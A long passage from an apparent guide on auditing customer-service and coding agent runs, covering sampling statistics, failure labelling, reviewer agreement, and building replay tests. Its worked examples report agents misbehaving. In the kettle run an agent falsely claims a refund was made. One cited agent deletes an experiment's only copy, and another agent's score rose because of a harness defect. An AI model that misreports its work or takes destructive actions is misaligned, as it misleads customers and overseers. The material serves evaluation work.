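Very small audits can show even less. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) checked three judges that look for coding agents overstepping their instructions. A person read ten runs per judge, including three that the judge had clearly passed, and found no misses. Including passed runs is good practice, but with only three per judge, as many as 63% of the runs a judge passed could still be bad.

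### How many unflagged runs to read

The table below shows how the range narrows if 2% of the unflagged runs that reviewers read are bad and the estimate for flagged runs stays at 1,500.

| Unflagged runs read | Bad runs found | 95% interval for the unflagged rate | Share of bad runs the filter catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.24–7.0% | 31–93% |
| 200 | 4 | 0.55–5.0% | 39–85% |
| 400 | 8 | 0.87–3.9% | 45–78% |
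| 800 | 16 | 1.1–3.2% | 49–73% |

Reviewing a hundred unflagged runs is enough to show that the filter misses something, but estimating roughly how much takes several hundred. Lawyers who search large document collections call the share of relevant items in the unreviewed part "elusion". *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes their "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. With a sample that size and elusion near 2%, the margin would be about half a point, and the shop could estimate that its filter catches between 54% and 68% of the runs it should flag. But reading that many runs would take the reviewers 12 weeks.

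Webber found that drawing 20% of reviews from flagged runs and 80% from unflagged runs kept the interval close to its narrowest under various conditions. For the shop, reading 40 flagged and 160 unflagged runs would narrow the interval by roughly a fifth without adding to the 200 reviews. But the standard error of the filter's precision would rise from 4.9 to 7.7 points, and engineers would get about 27 failures to study instead of 62.

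The shop can also use its weekly random picks, which already show what share of failures trigger a signal, as the audit. In the first month it reads 100 random runs a week, about 95 of them unflagged, so four weeks supply about 380 unflagged runs if the agent and the filter stay the same. The shop only has to record whether the filter flagged each run.

A very good filter is easier to verify. If 300 unflagged runs contain no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the true failure rate. The filter would then have missed at most 475 runs and caught at least 76% of failures. Ruling out as few as 50 missed runs would take about 2,800 unflagged runs with no failures. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no method of choosing which run to read next can reduce that number below a few hundred on average, unless the shop makes assumptions about where the misses are.

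Every new version of the filter needs an audit on new runs, just as a judge needs testing on runs that weren't used to write its instructions. If engineers add a rule that flags the two missed runs, auditing the same 100 runs again will find no misses.

Fewer failures among unflagged runs don't necessarily mean a better filter, either. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the relationship:

unflagged failure rate = overall failure rate × (1 − share caught) / (1 − share flagged).

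For the shop, the failure rate among unflagged trajectories is 4.9% × 0.39 / 0.95, or 2%. If engineers halved every kind of failure, that rate would fall to about 1%, even though the filter would still catch only 61% of failures.

The audit is also sensitive to labelling errors. If reviewers wrongly mark 1% of the good unflagged runs as bad, they add about 470 false misses to the estimate. It is safer if reviewers don't know which runs the filter flagged. In Farahat's study, a reader's labels of which jobs were remote varied with pay about three times as steeply when the salary was shown, though the evidence for that difference was inconclusive.

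### Remedies and what they cost

Recording each run's chance of selection lets the shop weight its results as described earlier. This takes almost no storage. Reviewers have to review the runs that were drawn, because swapping a dull run for a more interesting one makes the recorded chances wrong.

Caps stop a few sources from filling the sample. Lim and Neo took one coding session from each software project in turn, up to four per project, and got 100 sessions from 41 projects. A random draw would have taken about 31 sessions from a single project. But capped runs need large weights. If the shop caps the reseller at five of its 10,000 runs, each one represents 2,000, and a single failure among the five adds four percentage points to the estimated failure rate. The shop should therefore cap the targeted picks and leave the random sample uncapped.

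The same idea works for kinds of failure. *Sampling Bias in Agent Traces*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, suggests a fixed-size store for each combination of error, tool and prompt version, so that one broken service can't crowd out everything else. These stores are useful for debugging, but they don't show how common each failure is.

Rotating signals reduces the influence of past findings on which trajectories get reviewed. Each month, the shop could give 30 of its 90 signal picks to signals it hasn't used recently, preferably ones based on failures that only the random picks revealed. New signals will probably raise more false alarms until engineers have tuned them. Changing the signals also makes weekly counts of flagged failures no longer comparable, so the shop has to follow trends in the random sample.

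The easiest remedy is to compare the sample with the pool on features the software already records, such as topic, length, language and customer type. Refund requests make up 4% of the shop's traffic, so 200 random picks should normally include between 3 and 14 of them, and 30 would suggest a fault in the draw. A targeted sample should differ from the pool, but the comparison can still reveal a neglected group, such as Spanish-language chats that make up 10% of the pool and none of the reviewed runs. A close match doesn't prove that the sample is fair, because runs with similar recorded features can still differ in other ways. The remote jobs that Farahat's model missed paid about 8% more than those it caught, even among postings that were similar on recorded features.

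### When weighting works

Weighting can correct an uneven sample only if every run in the pool had some chance of selection and the shop knows that chance.

| What reviewers read | Can weighting recover the pool's failure rate? |
|---|---|
| Random picks from both flagged and unflagged runs | Yes |
| Mostly long runs, plus a random sample of short ones | Yes |
| At most five random runs per customer | Yes, but heavy users' runs get large weights |
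| Only runs with complaints | No, because the other runs had no chance of selection |
| Only flagged runs | No, for the same reason |
| The 100 runs with the worst judge scores | No, for the same reason |

The shop can fix the last row by changing how it draws those 100 runs. It could give every run some chance of selection, with a higher chance for higher suspicion scores, instead of taking only the runs with the worst scores. Some reviews would then go to runs that look fine. Weighting still can't account for runs that the shop never recorded or had to exclude, or for failures that reviewers miss in the runs they read.

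## Reading and labelling trajectories

To miss fewer failures, the shop's reviewers need to follow the same steps for each run, look for the same things, and leave notes a colleague can check.

### One review from start to finish

The reviewer first reads the customer's request, because it determines what counts as an error. The annotators in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of invented information in industrial agents' work, began the same way. The reviewer then checks the outcome before reading the conversation. In the kettle run, the refunds table has no entry, and a reviewer who already knows this is less likely to believe the agent's confident closing message.

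The next task is to find the first consequential error, because later errors often follow from it. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs by agents that write software, operate computers or analyze scientific data. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. They count a step as an error if it meets three conditions:

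- the agent committed to a decision and did not merely read information
- the decision was wrong given what the agent knew at the time
- the decision led the task away from any path that could still solve it

Judging a step by the information the agent had at the time avoids hindsight bias. In the kettle run, calling the refund tool in step 4 was reasonable because the agent had no way to see that the card details had expired. Promising the refund in step 5 was wrong because the agent had just received the error.

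It is too strict for customer service to require that no path to success remain, since the shop could still pay the $48 after the false promise. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) checked 596 failed runs from simulated airline and retail service for a step that made the right result impossible. They found one in only 66 runs (11%), and in about 2% of the retail runs. In the other runs, the agent stopped while the goal was still reachable.

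A looser rule suits the shop better. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) marks the earliest step that introduces an error relevant to the failure, if that error is still unrepaired at the end. Under this rule, the first consequential error in the kettle run is at step 5.

If the error is hard to find by reading forward, the reviewer can work backward. The annotators in *CodeTracer* (2026) started from a failed software test and asked which earlier step had caused it. They repeated the question until they reached steps with no error, or a cause unrelated to the agent's decisions. In the kettle run, the missing refund leads back to the tool's error and then to the expired card, which wasn't the agent's fault. The reviewer still has to decide how the agent should have responded to the tool's error.

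Agent errors and service faults need separate labels because they need different fixes. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 agent runs with 841 labelled errors, and its labels show how easily annotators confuse the two. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent repeatedly sent badly formed requests to a page-scrolling tool. Annotators attached the error to the tool call in two steps and to the model in the next two, although the cause was the same. A simple rule would be to blame the agent for a bad request and the service for mishandling a good one.

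Service faults also affect test results. Anthropic found a six-percentage-point gap on one agent benchmark between the setups with the most and least computing resources.

Severity depends on the harm done, even if the run achieved its goal. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still counted the run as solved. Deshpande and colleagues rated each error's impact as low, medium or high. The shop could use "low" for a delay or annoyance, "medium" for a loss it can easily fix, and "high" for lasting harm, such as showing one customer's address to another.

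Finally, the reviewer writes a note that points to the evidence, because a second reviewer can't check a note such as "handled refund badly". In *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026), model-written reviews of coding agents end with short entries giving the aspect, severity and evidence, with links to the relevant place in the run.

### The kettle run, labelled

| Field | Label |
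|---|---|
| Request | Refund $48 for a kettle that arrived cracked |
| Outcome | No entry in the refunds table seven days after the chat |
| First consequential error | Step 5: the agent promised a refund after the tool had returned an error |
| First visible sign | Step 5 for a reviewer who has read step 4; none for the customer during the chat |
| Cause outside the agent | Step 4: the stored card details had expired |
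| Failure type | False claim of completion |
| Severity | Medium: the customer is $48 short, but the shop can still pay |
| Note | Tool error in step 4, refund promised in step 5, no refund recorded. The agent should have asked for another card or passed the case to staff. |

The separate field for the first visible sign follows *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), in which annotators marked both the root cause and the step where the failure first became visible. In long runs, the two can be far apart.

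A second reviewer might mark step 4 as the first error, because the record doesn't show the agent checking who the customer was. Whether that was a mistake depends on a rule outside the run. If customers must log in before they can chat, the agent may not need another check. The shop should settle the question once and write down the answer.

### From open notes to a fixed guide

A new team should write open notes before listing failure types. *AI Evals*, a guide by Husain and Shankar on hamel.dev, recommends this because reviewers who work through a checklist can overlook problems that aren't on it. Reviewers also change their minds about what good work looks like as they read more trajectories. The notes should cover anything that makes the product less useful, including missing features unrelated to the model.

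Husain and Shankar suggest that the team choose which problems to fix before looking for their causes. A reviewer can still note the error in step 4, which is plain from the record, and investigate later why the shop still had expired card details.

They recommend reading at least 30 runs before asking a model for suggestions, because its guesses can bias the reader. The team then groups similar notes. Suppose the shop's reviewers have written these four:

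- promised a refund after the refund tool had failed
- confirmed a new address that the system never saved
- said a manager would call, but created no request
- told the customer that refunds take five days, when the policy says ten

The first three notes describe a false claim of completion. The note about refund times resembles them, but in that case the agent misstated a policy and didn't claim to have done anything. A model can propose groups, but it may sort by topic instead of by problem. In Husain and Shankar's example, a model puts app crashes after login and slow logins under "login issues", although one is a stability problem and the other is a speed problem.

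The fixed guide then needs a definition for each type, an example that fits, a similar case that doesn't, and a rule for which step to mark.

*Canonical Procedural Actions* (Li, Li and Cheng, 2026) gives an unusually full record of this process. The labels described what a simulated retail agent was doing, such as presenting product options or asking for approval, rather than its failures. The annotators were separate language-model sessions, not people. They produced 98 different label names for the first 32 runs, which the researchers reduced to 19 entries. In four more rounds, each with 32 new runs, the annotators had to use an existing label, propose a new one, or abstain. The resulting guide had 24 entries.

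The researchers tested that guide on another 32 runs and froze it after finding no new kind of action and no recurring confusion. They then applied it to 244 more runs and saved any new proposals for a later version. The shop should do the same, because changing a definition halfway through a month makes the weekly counts impossible to compare.

### Measuring agreement between reviewers

Suppose two reviewers independently read the same 100 runs. Both pass 85 runs and both fail five. Each also fails five runs that the other passes, so they agree on 90%. But most runs are good, so two people who each failed 10% of runs at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

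kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two annotators agree on 90% of trajectories and would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Higher raw agreement doesn't always mean a higher kappa. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, annotators agreed on 98.6% of one agent's runs with a kappa of 0.86, and on 97.7% of another's with a kappa of 0.88.

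Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement and can handle more than two reviewers and missing labels. Values of alpha, kappa and the AC1 score from the Signals study are not directly comparable.

Several studies have measured how well people agree when they label agent runs. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for coding-agent runs, and two people then checked each full run and corrected the labels.

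| Study | How people labelled the runs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pisupati and colleagues | Three people read 15 runs, then one person read each of the rest | Alpha of 0.78 on whether a judge's criticism was right |
| Rahman and colleagues | Two people read each run and a third settled disputes | Kappa of 0.77 on whether there was a mistake, 0.73 on the first wrong step |
| *Failure as a Process* | Two people checked a model's draft for each of 1,184 failed runs | Kappa of 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label |
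| *CodeTracer* | Two people read a random 15% of the runs | Kappa of 0.73 on the critical step |
| Zhang and colleagues | More than one person read 294 of the runs | 40% of pairs chose the same step |

The 40% figure is a reason for caution when labelling long runs. In another 38% of Zhang and colleagues' pairs, the two chosen steps were more than 20 steps apart. Their runs averaged 156 steps, compared with about 30 for the software and computer tasks in Rahman and colleagues' study. The studies also used different tasks and definitions, so length may not explain the whole gap. The high kappas in *Failure as a Process* may be partly due to both reviewers starting from the same draft suggestions.

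Labellers usually agree more on broad categories than on narrow ones. When Rahman and colleagues had two models sort mistakes, kappa was 0.66 for ten broad families but 0.30 for the exact type. People show a similar pattern. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), Gao, Sun and colleagues sorted descriptions of agents from research papers, and two coders reached a kappa of 0.87 on main categories and 0.72 on subcategories. In *ATBench* (2026), three annotators matched the final labels 85% of the time on the kind of harm but 67% of the time on how the agent had failed. The shop should therefore start with about ten failure types and split one only when its cases need different fixes.

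High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right or useful. In the *Canonical Procedural Actions* test, the two model sessions' labels overlapped by 0.982 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap fell to 0.798 when the sessions also had to cite the same supporting events. Merging all 24 labels into one raised the overlap to 0.986, even though a guide with a single label would be useless.

### How well models locate errors

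Pisupati and colleagues' dataset, Counsel, shows how often a model's criticism of an agent is correct. Human reviewers checked 1,131 criticisms by judge models of customer-service and coding agents. Of these, 49% identified the right step and gave a sound reason, 26% identified the right step but gave a poor one, and 25% flagged a step that was fine. More reasoning helped, with one judge's share of false flags falling from 41% at low effort to 16% at high effort. Because the reviewers read only runs that a judge had flagged, Counsel doesn't show how many errors the judges missed.

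TRAIL is the older benchmark for this task. In 2025, the best model matched both the location and type of an error only 11% of the time. Madvil and colleagues at the evaluation company Deepchecks later tested GPT-5.4 on the same runs. When it read each run as a whole, 14.6% of the errors it reported on research tasks matched a human label in both location and type, as did 1.4% on software tasks. Their system raised these figures to 61.6% and 63.8% by having the same model judge one step at a time and adding checks on the whole run. However, the score counts only the errors that were reported, so a system could score well while missing many others.

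Finding the first mistake in a long run remains difficult. Rahman and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the best found it in 27% of software runs and 32% of computer-use runs. Their own much smaller model, trained on human labels, did better. On a 200-run subset of Zhang and colleagues' data, GPT-5.6 Sol found the exact step 17% of the time when it read the whole record at once, and 30% of the time with a method that first retrieves suspicious passages and then checks earlier instructions. The best method in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) averaged 34% across several kinds of task.

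Newer models may do better. The scores also partly reflect unclear labels, since people in Zhang and colleagues' study often disagreed about which step contained the error. A high score can also be meaningless. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time in their tests, because of how annotators had assigned the labels. The shop should check that a model beats this rule before relying on it to locate errors. Even then, a suggested step is best treated as a place to start reading.

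### Reading long trajectories

A reviewer can read a summary of a run of several hundred steps in a minute, but the summary may repeat the agent's mistakes. For example, a summary of the kettle run could easily say "Agent confirmed the damage and arranged a refund." Zhang and colleagues describe a travel-planning run in which an agent treated a nightly room price as the price for two nights. Later checks corrected a different part of the budget but not the room price, so a summary might say that the agent had checked and corrected the budget. Their annotators used model-written summaries to navigate the runs, but had to base every label on the original record.

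Husain and Shankar suggest showing the conversation first and hiding tool results until the reviewer needs them. This makes most runs easier to read, but it would hide the one line that matters in the kettle run. The shop's viewer should always display tool errors and not shorten them too much. Li, Li and Cheng's display shortened tool results to 110 characters, which could remove the reason for a failed refund.

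Search is useful for finding specific text, such as every mention of a refund. It is less helpful for finding steps the agent should have taken but didn't, such as an identity check, because a missing step leaves no text to find. A reviewer has to know that the check was required and notice that a search for it returns nothing.

Side-by-side views show where two runs of the same task diverge. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how they helped Marius Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic who was testing a newer model as a data analyst. The model scored nine points higher than its predecessor, and Buleandra read the transcripts before reporting the gain to Anthropic's researchers. The newer model tended to limit the number of rows its database queries returned by adding a LIMIT clause. This normally harmless habit happened to avoid a defect in the test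 harness, the software that runs the test. Once Buleandra repaired the harness, much of the gain disappeared.

The score correctly showed that the two models behaved differently, but not why. A side-by-side view draws attention to differences, so reviewers can miss mistakes that both agents make. If the shop's old and new agents both promise refunds after a tool error, their runs will match there even though both are wrong.

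### Second readings and the choice of expert

The shop doesn't need two people to read every run. With 200 reviews a week, its reviewers can read 174 different runs and have a second person reread 26 of them, or about 15%. At a failure rate of 5%, the standard error of a fully random sample is then 1.7 percentage points, compared with 1.5 if all 200 reviews were of different runs. The shop should choose the 26 at random from all 174, including runs that the first reviewer passed, or it won't learn how many failures that reviewer missed.

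The second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's labels. In TRAIL, reviewers who checked existing labels changed them on only 5% to 6% of the steps. That may mean the labels were good, but people also tend to accept an answer they can already see.

After measuring agreement, the two reviewers discuss the runs they labelled differently. Husain and Shankar recommend asking which part of the guide caused the disagreement, adding a rule or example, and relabelling the affected runs. If the reviewers still disagree, an expert decides and records the reason. In the kettle run, the new rule might be that logging in counts as an identity check for refunds under $100.

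Researchers can drop runs that remain ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues removed 60 of 1,200 for ambiguity or other problems with the labels. The shop can't do this in a random sample, because the remaining runs would no longer represent the week. It can instead mark the ambiguous runs as unclear and report a range. With 10 failures and four unclear runs among 200, the failure rate in the sample is between 5% and 7%.

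For most small and medium-sized companies, Husain and Shankar prefer one expert with the final say on quality. This saves time and keeps the labels consistent, but a lone expert can be consistently wrong. The shop could choose an experienced customer-service manager, who knows what the refund policy means in practice, and have an engineer help with tool errors. Outside annotators can follow clear rules but are less likely to notice that a correct answer would annoy a regular customer. The shop could mix a few runs from the previous month into each batch, without their old labels, to check the manager's consistency.

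Reading takes longer than teams may expect. Deshpande and colleagues report nearly two hours per run in TRAIL, including checks. Podivilov and colleagues call labelling long coding runs "exhausting and error-prone", but this is an impression from small internal trials, not a measurement of fatigue. The shop can measure fatigue by placing some already labelled runs at random points in the day and checking whether reviewers miss more failures late in a session. It should also shuffle the runs so that reviewers don't always read the same kind when they are tired.

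### When to stop adding failure types

Husain and Shankar advise reading at least 100 varied runs, and continuing until new ones stop adding or changing failure types. The Good–Turing estimate from the earlier section on failure rates can put a number on this. Suppose the shop's random samples have produced 60 failures, and six of them belong to types that reviewers have seen only once. The estimated chance that the next failure is of a new type is

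types seen once / failures reviewed = 6/60 = 10%.

If 2,500 runs fail each week, about 250 of them would fail in ways the reviewers haven't seen. The shop might keep revising its list until the estimate falls below 5%, then freeze the guide. It would still review runs every week.

Collecting 60 random failures at a failure rate of 5% takes about 1,200 random reviews, or 12 weeks at 100 a week, and the agent has to stay much the same throughout. As before, the estimate also depends on how finely the shop divides failures into types.

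The shop can also check its categories against a fresh batch of failures. Gao and colleagues applied their finished categories to descriptions they had set aside, and no new main category appeared. If the shop freezes its list and the next 30 random failures all fit it, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10% on the chance that a failure falls outside the list.

The Good–Turing estimate fails for targeted samples because it assumes that the next failure will come from the same source as those already counted. Suppose reviewers collect 60 failures from runs with a refund error and find 50 false refund claims and 10 wrong amounts. No type appears only once, so the estimate is zero, even though the sample contains no information about delivery problems. If reviewers instead pick one failure from each of 60 clusters, nearly every type may appear only once, which pushes the estimate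 toward 100%.

The shop can still add failure types from targeted samples to its list, as long as it leaves those runs out of the calculation. The 10% will then overstate the chance of a failure that the guide doesn't cover, because some types that are new to the random sample will already be on the list.

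## Turning a reviewed trajectory into a repeatable test

By the end of a week, the shop's reviewers have labelled 200 runs, and a few of these can become tests. Promoting every failure would be a mistake, because each test takes work to build and a faulty one can mislead engineers for months. A run is worth promoting if it meets four conditions:

- The failure does real harm or happens often.
- The shop can say what the right result would have been.
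- Engineers can rebuild the data and files the agent started with.
- The case adds something that the existing tests don't cover.

For the second condition, Anthropic suggests that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passes. If the shop's managers disagree about a refund, they need to settle the policy before anyone writes a test for it. The fourth condition keeps the suite from filling up with tests for the same fault. If reviewers find 40 false refund claims that all stem from expired cards, two or three tests are enough.

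The following invented run meets all four conditions:

1. A customer asks for $62 back because a toaster arrived dented.
2. The order tool shows that the toaster arrived 41 days ago.
3. The policy tool shows that customers have 30 days to claim a refund for damaged goods.
4. The agent refuses and explains the limit.
5. The customer asks it to cancel the order instead and put the money back on the card.
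6. The agent calls the refund tool, which pays out $62.
7. The agent confirms the payment.

Every tool worked, the closing message is true and the customer is happy. The first consequential error is in step 6, where the agent paid a $62 refund it had just refused. The loss is small, but any customer could use the same trick.

### Choosing where the test starts

The shop first replaces the customer's personal data under the privacy rules it set for the pool, but it must keep the facts that decide the case. If the software changes dates to hide when the chat happened, it must shift them all by the same number of days, so that the toaster still arrived 41 days earlier. The test also needs a fixed date for "today". Otherwise, an order that arrived 20 days ago would exceed the 30-day limit in less than two weeks, and the right answer would change from a refund to a refusal without anyone editing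 the test.

The shop can then start the test from the customer's first message. A second model would play the customer, with instructions to rephrase the request after a refusal. Alternatively, the shop can keep steps 1 to 5 as a fixed prefix and let the new agent take over at step 6.

A trial that starts from the prefix reaches the difficult moment every time. Suppose the new agent wrongly pays 20% of customers who rephrase after a refusal, but only 30% of restarted chats get that far. In the others, the agent might immediately offer to pass the case to staff, or the simulated customer might give up. Only 6% of restarted trials would then show the fault, so ten of them would have a 46% chance of showing it at least once, compared with 89% for ten trials from the prefix.

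But the prefix contains the old agent's words. The new agent might have refused more clearly, and the customer might not have tried again. A prefix therefore measures how the agent handles a situation, not how often it gets into one. Still, using another model's prefixes may not distort results much. When Williams and colleagues replayed ChatGPT conversations with a newer model, most of their largest forecasting errors came from the replay environment rather than from the prefixes. For the toaster case, a prefix is the better regression test, and a few restarted chats can show whether the agent handles such customers well from the beginning.

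The cut should come just before the first consequential error. Cutting the run after step 6 would instead test whether the agent notices and reports its own mistake, which is also useful. The test also has to include any changes the agent made before the cut. The toaster agent had only looked things up by step 5, but a coding agent may already have edited a dozen files. *VERSE* (2026), a study of software that improves coding agents, reruns the recorded commands and edits in order. The agent then continues on its own, and the task's tests grade the final code.

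### Restoring the data and writing the grader

For the toaster test, engineers need a small database with the order, the customer and an empty refunds table, plus the refund policy as it stood that week. They also need the agent's instructions, tool definitions and model settings. tianpan.co's *The Snapshot Trace Test* recommends picking three recorded runs and checking whether the team can still reconstruct the exact requests. A team that can't should fix its recording before building tests.

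Every trial needs a fresh copy of the database. If a refund from the first trial is still in the table, the agent in the second may see that the shop has already paid and refuse the refund for the wrong reason. Leftover data can also give an agent an unfair advantage, as Anthropic saw in some internal tests when Claude read the code history from earlier trials.

The grader for the toaster test could check three things:

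- The refunds table has no entry for the toaster.
- The agent doesn't tell the customer that a refund is coming.
- The agent explains the 30-day limit or offers to pass the case to staff.

Code can check the first, and a judge model can check the other two. With only the first check, an agent that never replied would pass.

A test can instead compare the new agent's tool calls with the recorded ones. tianpan.co favors this for regression tests, requiring the same tools in the same order but allowing some variation in the arguments. Anthropic considers such checks too rigid because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't expect, so it prefers to grade what the agent produced.

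Matching the recorded calls would be wrong for the toaster run, because they include the improper refund and a corrected agent would fail. Even with a good recording, an agent would fail for checking the policy before checking the order, which is harmless. Checking steps makes more sense when a missing step is itself the fault, such as a correct refund without an identity check. The shop can write a narrow rule that requires an identity check at some point before any refund and leaves the rest of the path open. Huo and colleagues observe that developers often look at such steps while debugging but rarely turn those checks into automated tests.

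### Reference solutions, paired cases and trials

A reference solution is an attempt known to be correct that passes every grader, which shows that the task is possible and that the graders accept a correct answer. In the toaster case, it could be a reply that refuses the refund, explains why and offers a staff review. The shop should also run the graders on attempts that ought to fail, starting with the original run and one in which the agent does nothing.

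Anthropic warns that when a strong model fails a task in all of many trials, the task is more often broken than too hard. Its Opus 4.5 model at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a published set of research tasks. One grader had rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…, and some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. The model scored 95% after researchers fixed such problems and ran it in less restrictive software.

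An agent can pass the toaster test by refusing every refund, so the shop needs a paired case in which paying is right. In the restarted version, engineers can change only the delivery date, to 20 days ago. In the prefix version, that change would make the recorded refusal in step 4 wrong, so the customer's next message could instead say that they reported the dent on the third day. The agent should then pay if the shop's records confirm the report and its policy goes by the reporting date. Together, the two prefix tests check whether the agent can tell a reworded request from new information.

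Engineers should run the faulty version of the agent first. If it passes 20 trials out of 20, the test can't show whether a fix has worked. They then need to run enough trials of the new version. If the new version still pays improperly 10% of the time, it will pass five trials in a row 59% of the time. Engineers would need 29 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Mixed results are common. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 combinations of model and agent software three times on each of 242 coding tasks. In 22.8% of the task-combination pairs, some runs passed and others failed. Two metrics are commonly used to summarize such results. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, suits a coding tool whose user can pick the attempt that works. Pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, suits the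 refund policy better because every customer gets only one attempt.

### Four ways to recreate the tools

A test agent can't use the shop's real refund tool, so engineers need a substitute:

| Method | What the agent receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded responses | The results saved in the original run | There is no result for a call the original agent never made |
| Restored container or database | Real output from a copy of the original files or data | Missing information in the record leaves gaps in the copy |
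| Read-only services | Real data that the agent can't change | The data may have changed since the run |
| Tool simulator | Plausible results from a language model or a program | A plausible result can be wrong |

Recorded tool responses take few resources to replay and are the same every time. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes using them to compare models. A new model receives the tool results from an old investigation, and the software checks whether it reaches the same conclusions. Rerunning the investigation on live systems would give different results because those systems have changed, but a live rerun can show whether someone has since resolved the problem.

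A test that replays every step from a recording can't detect a fix, because the new code never runs. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, showed this with six small incidents, including a refund whose amount came from the order number. For each incident, they tested the faulty tool, a corrected version and a version with a harmless edit. Full replay failed all three versions in all six incidents. Their method, cut-point replay, takes the model's first request from the recording but runs the tool live. It failed the faulty tool and passed the other two versions every time. The researchers wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together and used simulated models, so the results show that the mechanism works but don't measure how many real faults it would catch.

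The steps that have to run live depend on what the shop has changed. If engineers make the refund tool reject late claims, they can replay the model's request and run only the new tool. If they change the agent's instructions, they have to run the model too.

Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the corrected tools. Cut-point tests detected 51 of them. Another 110 made no difference for the recorded input, so no test from those recordings could have caught them. The toaster test has the same limitation. If an engineer set the limit to 40 days by mistake, the tool would still reject a claim after 41 days, so the shop should also test orders that arrived 30 and 31 days ago.

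A container is an isolated copy of the software and files that an agent needs. Filling it is the hard part, because a trace contains only what the agent saw. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to rebuild developers' workspaces from recorded coding sessions. These agents restore the files that appear in the trace, fill gaps by inference or from public sources, and undo changes made during the session. The system then repeats the original tool calls, and a model scores from 0 to 1 how closely each result matches the recorded one. The agents repair what doesn't match and try again, and people check the final version.

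The average score was 0.9175, and the researchers accepted 82.6% of the workspaces. A high score means the copy behaves correctly wherever the original agent looked. But a new agent may open a file the original agent never touched, and its contents may be a guess.

Tool simulators can answer calls that nobody recorded. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a test of agents that use personal apps, relies on simulators written in code. To compare them fairly with the real tools, its researchers rebuilt the starting data from each trace and loaded it into the simulator. The simulated responses were roughly three times as similar to the real ones as those of a baseline simulator, which returned generic error messages. That difference would matter for the kettle run, where the agent can learn from "card expired", but not from "request failed", that it should ask for another card. A language model that simulates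 tools also needs testing. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests such models by comparing each simulated step with an answer that code can verify.

The shop's order and refund tools follow simple rules, so a short program with a small database can replace them. A language model is more useful for simulating tools with unpredictable output, such as web search.

### OpenAI's simulated coding tools

Coding agents are much harder to replay than refund agents, since one run can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and services. Rebuilding those files and services is often impractical, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

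Williams and colleagues tried a language model as a tool simulator on the roughly 120,000 internal Codex runs mentioned earlier. They kept the beginning of each run and had a newer model, GPT-5.5, redo the final turn, while GPT-5.4 supplied the tool results. The simulator had four aids:

- the original run, so that it could repeat recorded results, including temporary failures
- a container with the code as it stood at the time, in which it could execute commands
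- a searchable database of tool calls and results from other conversations
- read-only access to network services

Another GPT-5.4 model was then given the shared beginning of a run with two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid seemed to help on its own, and combining them helped more.

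This doesn't prove that the agent behaved as it would have with real tools, partly because the result shows only what one model could detect. The researchers improved the instructions for the simulator and the detecting model in turn over eight rounds, but a better detector might still find differences.

More importantly, a simulated result can look real but get the detail that matters wrong. If a simulated order tool reports that the toaster arrived 14 days ago instead of 41, the reply looks normal. The agent would then be correct to pay the refund, but the test would record a policy violation or miss a real one. The original run is also less useful to the simulator when the new model takes a different path, which is when new kinds of behavior are most likely to appear.

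Comparing behavior in the replayed and real runs is a more direct check. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4, the rates of several kinds of misbehavior were similar to those in the real runs. This is stronger evidence than the guessing test, though the averages can be similar even when individual runs contain errors. For a new model, nobody can make this comparison until people are using it.

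### From coding sessions to executable tasks

Software development is well suited to automated test building, because the developer's finished change shows what a right answer looks like. Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, describe a system at Meta that works as follows:

1. It finds conversations in which a single request to a coding assistant led to a code change that the company adopted.
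2. It removes template messages, requests that name the finished change, and requests that tests can't check, such as questions about how code works.
3. It reverses the change in the current code, because Meta's older build tools expire. If later edits get in the way, it drops the task.
4. It looks for existing tests that the change probably affects, and a language model discards those with no real connection to it.
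5. It runs the remaining tests three times on the reversed code. The first two runs are warm-ups, because new test machines often fail for unrelated reasons. A test qualifies only if it fails the third time.

The agent under test gets the developer's original words. It passes if the tests that failed on the reversed code now succeed.

An earlier version of the system ran every candidate test once before checking its relevance, and random machine failures caused it to accept tests unrelated to the change. Checking relevance before running the tests produced 132 tasks instead of 108.

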